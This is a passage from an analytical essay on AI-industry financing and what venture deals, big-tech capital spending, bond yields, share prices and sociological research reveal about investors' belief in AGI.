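Cahn's argument didn't depend on whether AGI was coming, but his colleagues Pat Grady and Sonya Huang took up that question in their January 2026 essay "2026: This is AGI". They defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, and said that agents able to work on long tasks already had it. This is a far lower standard than OpenAI's or DeepMind's. It suits a venture firm because it gives founders a reason to start companies now, without waiting for a breakthrough. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic,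 which gives it a reason to favour that conclusion. The essay doesn't contradict Cahn's, because AGI by its definition could exist while the companies that make it still earned too little to cover the cost of their data centres.

OpenAI's talks with investors in autumn 2026 were also about products, as far as outsiders can tell. Its March round had valued it at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after. By mid-September, investors had proposed another private round at about $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). To support the higher price, OpenAI pointed to growing demand for its coding tool, Codex, and to its latest models. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had shown staff slides of fast revenue growth and called a stock-market listing "another fundraise",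 according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

The $1.25 trillion reported in November was much closer to the investors' offer than to OpenAI's figure. All these numbers come from unnamed people, some of whom presumably wanted to influence the price. If the numbers are roughly right, the two sides argued over a $300 billion difference mainly in terms of software sales. But those sales are now about $10 billion a quarter and would have to grow a great deal to justify either figure.

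In August 2025, Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI" and that someone would lose a phenomenal amount of money, but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. These opinions are consistent, since most AI companies could fail even if one of them built AGI. OpenAI still raised $122 billion seven months later.

### Why the largest technology companies keep spending

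Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft are making the biggest bets on AI by spending on their own buildings and equipment, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. They spend far more on these than any investor has put into a lab. The table shows what they spent in 2025 and what they told shareholders to expect in early 2026.

| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of February 2026 |
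|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $131 billion | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175 billion to $185 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115 billion to $135 billion |
| Microsoft | about $118 billion | no calendar-year figure; it spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 |

The three companies that gave plans expected to spend a total of $490 billion to $520 billion, about two-thirds to three-quarters more than the year before. By June, even Google was planning to raise $80 billion in outside money for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

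Executives give two reasons for this spending, and the first is demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in February that the company was earning money from new AI capacity as fast as it could install it. This reason doesn't depend on any view about AGI, although some of the demand comes from labs that spend investors' money. OpenAI alone made up 45% of Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders.

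The other defence is that spending too little would be worse than spending too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Google could find other uses for data centres it had built too early. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was planning for superintelligence in five years and having it arrive in three.

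These arguments make each company's decision depend on what its rivals do. David Cahn made this point in another 2024 essay, "The Game Theory of AI CapEx". In the invented example below, two companies each consider spending an extra $50 billion on data centres, and each thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI will result. If it does, a company that built alone gains $400 billion, or each gains $200 billion if both built. A company that waited while its rival built loses its existing business, worth $1,000 billion. The table gives one company's expected result.

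| | The rival builds | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds | −$40 billion | −$30 billion |
| The company waits | −$50 billion | 0 |

If the rival waits, the company should wait too, because a 5% chance of $400 billion is worth only $20 billion. If the rival builds, the company should build, because it expects to lose $40 billion by building and $50 billion by waiting. Both would be better off if neither built. But once each is more than 75% sure that the other will build, both build and expect to lose money.

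The example also shows how little belief in AGI the spending requires. A company with no rival should build only if it thinks AGI is at least 12.5% likely, but a little over 4% is enough if a rival is certain to build. An outsider who inferred from the spending that the company thought AGI at least 12.5% likely could be wrong by a factor of three. The companies can't easily agree to hold back, because competition law restricts such agreements and each would have reason to suspect the other of building in secret.

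The numbers in the example are invented, and the result depends on how much AI threatens the existing business. Google's search business would be in danger if a rival's AI answered people's questions better. Apple seems to feel less threatened. It spent only about $13 billion on capital projects in its 2025 financial year, and in January 2026 it arranged to use Google's Gemini models in its own products. A company can stay out of the race if it expects to be able to buy good models from the winner. Real data centres also earn money from ordinary cloud customers, which makes building them less costly than in the example.

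### Profits that don't depend on AGI

Suppliers can get shares in labs cheaply by funding their own customers. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of about 75%, roughly Nvidia's recent level, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, so Nvidia has in effect paid $2.5 billion for $10 billion of shares. This works only if nobody else would have bought the chips. When chips are scarce, Nvidia could have sold them to another customer for $10 billion in cash, so the shares cost it the full amount. Such deals are therefore most attractive to a supplier when other demand is weakening. The same reasoning applies to the cloud companies that sell computing to OpenAI and Anthropic.

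Many institutions want to hold shares in all the large AI companies without trying to pick a winner. Axios expected most institutions to do this and "effectively index Big AI's circular economy". A fund that tracks a stock index has to buy a company's shares once the index includes it. Managers who choose their own shares are often judged against an index, so leaving out a company worth $1.5 trillion is a large bet, and they could lose their jobs if the price rises. We can infer almost nothing about what managers think of AGI from investments made for these reasons.

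Some investors also plan to sell to later ones at a higher price. Suppose a person thinks a share is worth $60 on its likely profits, but sees an even chance that somebody will pay $150 for it next year. If they could otherwise sell it for $60, it makes sense to pay up to $105. In a New Yorker column written after Aschenbrenner's crash (2026, translated as *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？*), John Cassidy places AI near the end of the "mania" stage in the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's account of bubbles, when people who missed the early gains rush to catch up. He cites record purchases of options that pay off if the market rises, and a survey in which about a fifth of men aged 18 to 29 traded shares every day.

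The scaling claim can still influence investors who don't believe it. Someone who buys to resell only has to expect later buyers to pay more, and those buyers may believe in AGI. A forecast such as Aschenbrenner's can therefore raise the price that even investors who think it is nonsense will pay. Professional traders can also misjudge what later buyers will pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the trading firm Jane Street, an early investor in Anthropic, lost money on a stake in Aschenbrenner's fund.

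### A circular deal with numbers

Critics of the AI boom often complain that the same companies fund, supply and buy from one another. SoftBank's dealings with OpenAI are a good example, because SoftBank has published many of the figures. Singh describes most of these dealings in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*.

1. SoftBank borrows. In September 2026 it announced foreign-currency bonds worth about 1.76 trillion yen, its largest such sale, to help fund another investment in OpenAI, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*.
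2. SoftBank pays OpenAI. It sent $10 billion on 1 October, the last of three equal payments that began in April, 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports.
3. OpenAI becomes SoftBank's tenant. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company, is expected to build, own and run an eight-gigawatt data-centre campus in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI's rent will go to a company that SoftBank backs.
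4. SoftBank records a profit. At the end of September it valued the $54.6 billion it had invested by then at $99.6 billion, a gain of $45 billion that it has not turned into cash.
5. SoftBank borrows again. It has raised a $10 billion loan with terms tied to the value of its OpenAI shares. The shares aren't formally collateral, but if their value falls far enough, SoftBank has to put up more cash or repay the loan.

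Nothing here is improper in itself, and a landlord who invests in a tenant can make money from both the rent and the investment. The Ohio campus would cost around $400 billion, based on a common industry estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips. That is more than six times what SoftBank has invested in OpenAI. Most of the money for the campus must come from outside the two companies, from lenders and other investors and eventually from OpenAI's paying customers. According to the self-published column, OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and a loss of $10.9 billion, so for now investors would also cover some of the rent.

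The parts could fail together. If OpenAI's sales disappointed, its shares would lose value just as its ability to pay rent came into doubt, and SoftBank might have to find cash for the loan when lenders were least willing to provide it. Counting the last payment at cost, SoftBank's stake could still lose about 41% of its value before it was worth less than SoftBank paid. But shareholders already treat the two companies as closely linked. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.58% on 20 November, during a wider sell-off of technology stocks, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off* (2026).

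The valuation in the fourth step also depends on very few people. A private company's price changes when someone buys new shares, so investors who buy less than 1% of OpenAI can change the reported value of everyone else's holdings. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, SoftBank's 13% stake would be worth about $162 billion, and SoftBank could report another large gain without receiving any money from OpenAI.

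### Money for other methods

Three critics of the scaling claim have raised a great deal of money, which suggests that investors care about more than that claim. One of them, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo before he founded Ineffable Intelligence.

| Company and founder | Thesis | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever | Superintelligence needs a way of learning that generalises as well as people do | $1 billion in September 2024; $2 billion in April 2025 | $5 billion, then $32 billion |
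| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | AI needs models of the physical world, learned from more than text | $1.03 billion in March 2026 | $3.5 billion before the new money |
| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | AI should learn from its own experience by reinforcement learning, without relying on human data | $1.1 billion in April 2026 | $5.1 billion |

These rounds add up to about $5.1 billion, roughly 4% of what OpenAI raised in its March 2026 round alone. The gap is weak evidence that investors strongly prefer scaling, because young research companies have few customers to serve and couldn't sensibly spend $100 billion. Their valuations are more informative. None of the three had a product or meaningful revenue when it raised this money, so investors could not have been paying for current sales. In that respect these are purer bets on future AI than shares in Anthropic, and they assume that scaling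 today's chatbots will leave something important for others to find.

Many of the same investors have backed both sides. Sequoia backed Sutskever in 2024 and co-led Silver's round, while also owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in all three of the newer companies as well as in OpenAI, and hopes to sell chips to all of them. This is normal for a venture firm, because one very large success can pay for many failures. An investor who puts $100 million into each of five labs makes money if one stake grows tenfold, even if the other four become worthless. Such an investor has to believe that somebody will build something very valuable, but doesn't have to decide who will build it or how.

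The founders' reputations probably mattered at least as much as their theories. Sutskever helped build OpenAI, LeCun has a Turing Award, and outsiders can check those records much more easily than an unpublished idea about learning. Famous researchers are also valuable to larger companies. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and when Sutskever refused, Meta hired the lab's chief executive, Daniel Gross. An investor in such a lab therefore has some chance of a profitable sale even if the research never leads to AGI.

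## What market prices reveal about belief in AGI

Market prices avoid some of the problems with investors' own explanations because they combine the judgements of many people who lose money when they are wrong. The best-known attempt to infer beliefs about AGI from prices uses government bonds rather than AI company shares, since the US Treasury owes its bondholders the same amount whichever lab succeeds.

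### The interest-rate test

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that investors did not expect transformative AI any time soon. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or makes humanity extinct. Both prospects give people less reason to save. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in fifteen years can spend more today, and someone who expects to be dead by then has no use for savings. Less saving leaves less money to lend, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

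The simplest version of the theory is

r = ρ + γg + x

Here r is the yearly real interest rate over some period, ρ is people's impatience to spend now, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and x is the yearly risk of extinction. Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, and nobody expects extinction. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the real rate is about 8%.

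Actual rates were far lower, with US real rates at 1.6% for both ten-year and 30-year bonds at the end of 2022. In a version of the model that allowed for uncertainty about when AI would arrive, a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raised the 30-year rate by about three percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2027 raised it by 13. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought such AI was unlikely for decades or the bond market was badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates.

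That bet has paid off so far. The ten-year real yield, the yearly return on an inflation-linked bond held to maturity, reached 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Ordinary ten-year yields rose 0.90 percentage points over the past year, and Vizer (2026), in *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, attributes the whole rise to the real yield, since expected inflation fell.

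Suppose, for illustration, that the economy will grow 2% a year for the next ten years unless AGI arrives after five years and raises growth to 30%. With the same ρ and γ as before and no risk of extinction, the ten-year real yield depends on how likely investors think AGI is.

| Chance of AGI after five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

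The yield rises slowly at first because a safe bond is worth most in the future where people are still relatively poor, so that future has more influence on its price. A rise of 0.90 points would correspond to a chance of about 12%, but this is not a reliable measure of what investors now believe, because government borrowing and central bank policy also move real yields, and the formula tends to predict rates that are too high even without AI. Still, a yield of 2.91% is very hard to reconcile with most investors expecting explosive growth by the early 2030s.

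### Why low rates don't rule out AGI

The test is about explosive growth, which AGI might not bring. If organisations took decades to adopt it, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, growth might rise from 2% to 4%, and interest rates would rise by perhaps two percentage points. Investors seem to doubt even that. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein argued in August 2026 that real rates were lower than a lasting productivity boom would imply, judging by the boom that began in the mid-1990s. During that boom, output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7%.

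Uncertainty can also keep optimism about growth from raising interest rates. When people are unsure how rich they will be, they save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. In a common version of the formula, this effect subtracts ½γ²V from the real rate, where V is the variance of growth. With ρ at 1%, γ at 2, expected growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the real rate is 3%. If news about AI raises expected growth to 3% but the standard deviation to 15 points, the rate falls to 2.5%, even though people expect to be richer on average.

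AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who gets the money. The economist Caleb Maresca has written two papers, both described by Blockworks, that reach opposite conclusions. In one, people who expect AI to replace their labour compete to buy a share of its future earnings, which pushes interest rates up. In the other, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. This can happen if AI enriches shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages.

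Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth consists of. If people expect more of what they already have, an extra dollar will matter less to them later, but if they expect a treatment that reverses ageing, they may want to save every dollar they can for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, though extinction risk would still raise rates.

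Evidence on extinction risk has to be indirect. Chow and colleagues cite research on people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life. Those who learned early that they carried it were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. But a medical diagnosis is personal and fairly certain. An investor can think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still pay into a pension, because the pension matters in the other 90% of cases.

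### Bond yields around model releases

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, other researchers have looked at changes in rates using event studies, which compare prices shortly before and after a piece of news. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They followed US bond yields for 30 trading days (about six weeks) on either side of each date, and also used a shorter window of 15 days.

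Long-term yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the theory behind the interest-rate test, yields should rise if releases make investors expect faster growth or more danger. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one. The evidence was stronger when they split the releases by whether the expected date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases). Yields fell clearly only around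 releases in the first group, and that result was significant in both windows.

This pattern is good evidence that bond investors respond to AI progress, but it doesn't show what they conclude from it. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in the standard model with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would take almost 1.5 points off expected growth or almost 3 points off the yearly chance. They acknowledge that these numbers seem surprisingly large. It would also be odd for good news about AI to make investors expect a poorer future.

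Extreme outcomes cannot fully explain the bond price movements. If money becomes worthless, because everyone is dead or everything is free, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds become equally worthless. A change in the chance of that happening should therefore move both prices in the same proportion, but ordinary long-term bonds gained more.

Other explanations are compatible with investor optimism. AI may shift wealth towards shareholders and away from the people who buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's second paper, or towards rich households that save much of what they gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest a third, that faster growth makes the US government a safer borrower because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending hardly changes. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would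 add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. Around 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points over three days. By their figures, less than 0.01 points of extra growth a year would explain that fall, which is a very modest bet on AI despite the paper's title. Andrews and Farboodi also note that the price of insurance against a US default did not move as this explanation implies.

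People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same study. An early version came out in 2025 and covered only releases from 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) responded to that version and answered its title question "No". By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously. The first conclusion relies on the standard model, in which falling yields mean lower expected growth or fewer extreme outcomes, while the second requires only that investors changed their minds about something important.

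Later research makes the effect look smaller and less certain. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose by about 0.1 points around the typical release of an open-weight model, one that anybody can download. With those releases included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. However, *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, found that long-term yields tended to fall on 43 release days.

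Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, asked whether AI explains why long-run real rates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They used four models to estimate the real rate investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, then added up its changes in the three days around each of 26 AI releases. In total, the estimated rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, or about 0.01 points per release. Most of the rise since 2020 came between 2021 and 2023, much of it before ChatGPT existed, so AI was an unlikely cause. Their data end in September 2025 and don't cover the large rise in 2026.

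The larger estimates also warrant caution. If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered real yields by 0.1 percentage points, their combined effect would have been a three-point drop. Instead, the ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 2% in December 2025. Either other news more than offset the effect, much of it faded, or the study's estimates are too high.

### Share prices and DeepSeek

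Share prices are even harder to interpret than bond yields. AGI could raise companies' profits, but fast growth also brings higher interest rates, which make distant profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would lower share prices too. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or Nvidia's shares.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranked US firms by their exposure to AI, estimated from the previous 13 weeks, and found that the stocks of the most exposed firms did better than those of the least exposed around major AI model releases. Investors apparently expected the new models to help some companies at the expense of others. They could expect this of any useful software, so the result doesn't show that they believed in AGI.

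In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek accidentally tested how much investors valued scaling. It released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January. It had earlier reported that the final training run of the underlying model, V3, cost only about $5.6 million in chip time, excluding staff, research and earlier experiments. Over the following weekend DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Constellation and Vistra, two power companies that hoped to supply data centres, fell by about 21% and 28%. Apple rose by about 3% and Meta by about 2%.

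Meta did not fall with Nvidia, which suggests that investors still had faith in AI. They seem to have worried that good models would need far fewer chips and much less electricity. A sudden one-in-three chance of Nvidia losing half its future profits, for example, would explain the size of its fall. Investors had lost confidence in spending on compute rather than in AGI. Someone who believed that compute leads to AGI could even have taken the news as a sign that AGI was closer, since a more efficient lab gets further with the same chips.

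Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day. They fell again in April, when the United States announced large tariffs, but were back at their pre-DeepSeek price in June. By the end of October the company was worth $5 trillion, up from about $3.5 trillion before the sell-off. Private investors also raised their valuation of OpenAI, from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion in March 2025.

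The usual explanation is the Jevons paradox, the old observation that more efficient steam engines increased total coal use. Similarly, if a new method halves the compute needed for each task and customers then run three times as many tasks, demand for compute rises by half. Microsoft's Satya Nadella made this argument on the day of the sell-off, and the large technology companies went on to increase their spending on data centres.

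The episode has obvious flaws as an experiment. R1 had been public for a week before the price fell, so the timing depended on when traders noticed, and much else happened during the months the recovery took. Still, it is decent evidence that cheaper AI did not reduce demand for chips. It doesn't help much in judging whether the extra chips will produce AGI, because Nvidia earns the same money whatever customers use them for.

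### From a price to a probability

People sometimes try to calculate investors' belief in AGI directly from a lab's valuation. Suppose the lab would be worth $0.8 trillion as a fast-growing software company and $10 trillion if it reached AGI first, both in today's money. If its price is P, its ordinary value S and its value with AGI A, the implied probability is

p = (P − S) / (A − S)

At a price of $1.5 trillion, roughly what buyers paid in Anthropic's offering, this gives 0.7 divided by 9.2, or about 8%. But if the software business alone is worth $1.5 trillion, the same price implies no belief in AGI. The result also depends heavily on the value assigned to AGI, which is just as uncertain.

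| Value as a software company | AGI worth $3 trillion | AGI worth $10 trillion | AGI worth $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 40% | 11% | 2% |
| $0.8 trillion | 32% | 8% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion | 17% | 3% | less than 1% |
| $1.5 trillion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody can observe S or A. Analysts who disagree about Anthropic's sales in 2030 could easily put its ordinary value anywhere in the first column, so the price can't reveal how much investors believe in AGI.

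Even if everyone agreed on the 8% figure, it would be the chance that this lab reaches AGI first and its shareholders keep the gains. If four labs each had that chance, the combined chance would be about 30%. Investors might also think AGI is very likely but expect competition, taxes or the lab's own directors to leave shareholders with little of the money.

The calculation also depends on the value of money in a world with AGI. If AGI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar may be worth only half as much to a shareholder as it would without AGI. An investor who pays a price that seems to imply an 8% chance would then believe the chance is about 14%. But a programmer who expects AGI to destroy her job might buy the shares as insurance and pay more than they are worth on average, and the calculation would then overstate how likely she thinks AGI is.

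### Spending as an implicit forecast

Companies' investment in chips and data centres is another possible measure of what they expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this spending as an implicit forecast by people with money at stake. For comparison, Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that was the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of times as much every year.

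There are good reasons not to rely on company spending as a measure of belief in AGI. The companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm what they say. They may be spending mostly to keep up with rivals, as in the earlier example of two competing companies. They also have plenty of cash and few equally attractive uses for it.

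A more formal approach is to estimate how much growth would make the spending worthwhile. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model that does this. In its moderate scenario, AI grows from roughly 3% of US economic output to 8%, adding about five percentage points to the economy by 2030. More dramatic results depend on assuming a 50% chance of a further productivity boom in each of two years. The method also assumes that companies are spending sensibly. If they are overbuilding, or racing to shut out rivals, it overstates the growth they expect.

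That moderate scenario may also explain why companies spend so much on AI while bond yields stay far below the levels in the interest-rate test. An industry worth 8% of the economy could pay for a huge number of data centres without raising growth to anywhere near 30% a year. Share prices, spending and bond yields would then be roughly consistent with a very profitable technology, and believers in imminent explosive growth would be a minority invested mostly in shares.

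### Official warnings

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) mostly ask who would be hurt if AI valuations fell, rather than whether AGI is coming. The European Central Bank raised the possibility of an AI-related bubble in November 2024. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp correction had increased and that valuations of AI-focused technology companies looked especially stretched. The five largest companies then made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, more than at any time in 50 years.

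The Bank of England's committee described two ways prices could fall. AI progress could run into shortages of power, data or materials, or a breakthrough could reduce the amount of infrastructure that powerful models need. Investors feared the second in the DeepSeek sell-off. Shares in chip makers and data-centre companies could therefore fall because of progress in AI research.

On the same day, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. A few days later the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that a crash was possible but less likely to cause a financial crisis, because companies had paid for most of the investment with their own cash rather than debt. His argument is weaker now that companies are expected to borrow more. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that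 AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

Optimism about AI also affects the wider economy. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote in *Progress and peril* that this optimism made it easier to borrow and raise money throughout 2025, outweighing worries about trade policy. If that confidence fell, credit could therefore become more expensive even for companies that have nothing to do with AI.

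These warnings were poor guides to timing, since AI valuations rose a great deal after October 2025. A crash also would not prove that the optimism had been useless. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which temporary optimism raises share prices and funds investment. In the model, an early correction returns the economy to where it started, but if the correction comes late enough, shareholders lose money while the economy keeps the extra capital and workers earn higher wages. How well this applies to AI depends on how long the equipment lasts. Buildings and power lines stay useful for decades, but the chips that make up much of the cost go out of date within several years.

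## Social and historical research on promises and funding

Economic models such as Caballero's take optimism about a technology as given and show how it affects prices and investment. Sociologists of expectations have paid more attention to how people create that optimism and what they use it for. They treat a forecast as something people use in the present to raise money, recruit allies and set priorities. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this approach as looking at the future instead of into it.

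### Promises that become obligations

Van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that promises turn into requirements. He and Arie Rip later described a cycle in which a researcher promises that a technology will do something valuable and a funder pays for the work. The money comes with targets, deadlines and salaries, so someone has to do what was promised. When the money runs low or the results fall short, the researcher needs a new promise. Many promises still fail, and Brown and Michael describe the past as "littered with failed futures".

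Anthropic's history fits this cycle well. In 2023 it promised investors a much better model and asked for up to $5 billion. By November 2026 it had raised far more and owed $895.4 billion under contracts. Revenue from its existing products could not cover that, so it had to promise much better models again. Promises can also commit people who did not make them. Joly and Le Renard (2021) argue that promises make a technology look necessary and coordinate the people who sign up to it. Power companies and chip makers, for example, now plan years ahead around the labs' forecasts.

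Vague promises can also put investors off. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, reports that open-ended promises influenced policymakers, but companies were reluctant to invest because nobody had said what customers would want. AI labs have mostly avoided this problem, probably because they had chatbots and coding tools to sell in the meantime.

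### Whether belief in scaling can make it true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a financially sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it will fail and all withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the idea to AI and criticizes many scenarios of AI catastrophe for leaving out how people's interpretations change events.

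Belief in scaling is only partly like the belief that a bank will fail, which can ruin the bank if enough depositors share it. Investors who believe in scaling can fund a training run, but their belief doesn't affect whether it produces AGI. Moore's law is a closer comparison. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes it as a lasting expectation among engineers that organized investment around repeated gains. Chip companies worked to a shared timetable because each expected its rivals to keep to it, but smaller transistors also had to be physically possible.

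In AI, investors who believe that scaling leads to AGI fund compute, the compute improves the models, and better models strengthen the investors' belief. Each round of this loop costs more than the last, so their confidence has to grow or scaling will slow down. For example, if every year the compute used for the largest models triples and the price per unit falls 30%, spending has to grow 2.1-fold a year, or more than ninefold in three years.

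The loop can break at any step. Lenders may refuse to fund the next data centre, or there may be no electricity to run it. More compute may stop improving the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that scaling laws are observed regularities that may fail beyond the range anyone has tested. Better models may not be worth their cost, and the same report gives OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 as an example. A better model can also weaken the belief that progress depends on more compute, as DeepSeek's did for a few months in 2025.

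Returns can also come too late, and a lab could go bankrupt before its promise comes true. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that if productivity gains take longer than investors expected, debts and high valuations build up in the meantime, and companies may automate more work just to justify what they have spent.

### The deep-hype argument

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a sociological case against the labs. He argues that ordinary hype follows a breakthrough or a product and fades when people are disappointed. Deep hype, in contrast, is a promise to transform civilization at some undefined time, so it is "nearly impossible to verify in the present" and continues to attract money and attention. He compares AGI to nuclear fusion and quantum computing, which he says also always seem just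 out of reach.

He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Frightening forecasts sustain the promise as well as hopeful ones do, because a company that warns of extinction also presents itself as the responsible party to prevent it.

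Belsunces Gonçalves bases his argument on statements and documents he selected, using ChatGPT to help find sources. He gives no rule for choosing them and did not count how often leaders made each claim. This is a reasonable way to develop a concept, but it can't establish how common deep hype is. He also has little evidence from investors about why they invested. At one point he writes that AGI counts as a fiction because it is not technically feasible, which assumes the answer to the main question.

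His claim about vagueness is partly right. Altman's prediction of "a few thousand days" can't be proved wrong until the late 2030s, and the many definitions of AGI let a speaker change the standard or announce success early. Two Sequoia partners did the latter when they wrote that agents had already reached AGI.

Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that AGI is always just out of reach has held up less well. If it were true, forecasts would stay about the same number of years away. Shane Legg's date of 2028 was 17 years away when he chose it in 2011 and is now about two years away. Amodei's earliest date has hardly moved since January 2025. Aschenbrenner expects the two leading labs to bring in more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which anyone will be able to check. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that AGI hype creates urgency without suggesting that the opportunity will soon close. In its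 2023 deck, Anthropic said nearly the opposite, that nobody would be able to catch up with the companies that had the best models of 2025 and 2026.

Measured progress is harder for Belsunces Gonçalves's theory to explain. He says that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI, so he could count every new result as adding to the hype. But we would also expect AI to solve open problems in mathematics if AGI were getting closer, and his theory offers no way to tell these two cases apart. A better test will come in 2028, when several leaders' predicted dates for AGI will have passed. If AGI has not arrived and investors accept new dates without asking for a lower price, he will have been right about the most important part of his theory.

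### The chat window

Fletcher and Khan suggest another reason people might overestimate how general these systems are. A program that answers immediately, in confident conversation, may seem more intelligent than one with a plainer interface, because people are used to judging each other by how well they talk. Fletcher and Khan do not test this hypothesis.

The idea that a chat format makes a program seem more impressive has some older support. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist using simple rules, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. OpenAI had sold developers access to GPT-3 since 2020 without causing nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT was also free and its model had been through more instruction training,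 so the chat format may not explain the whole difference.

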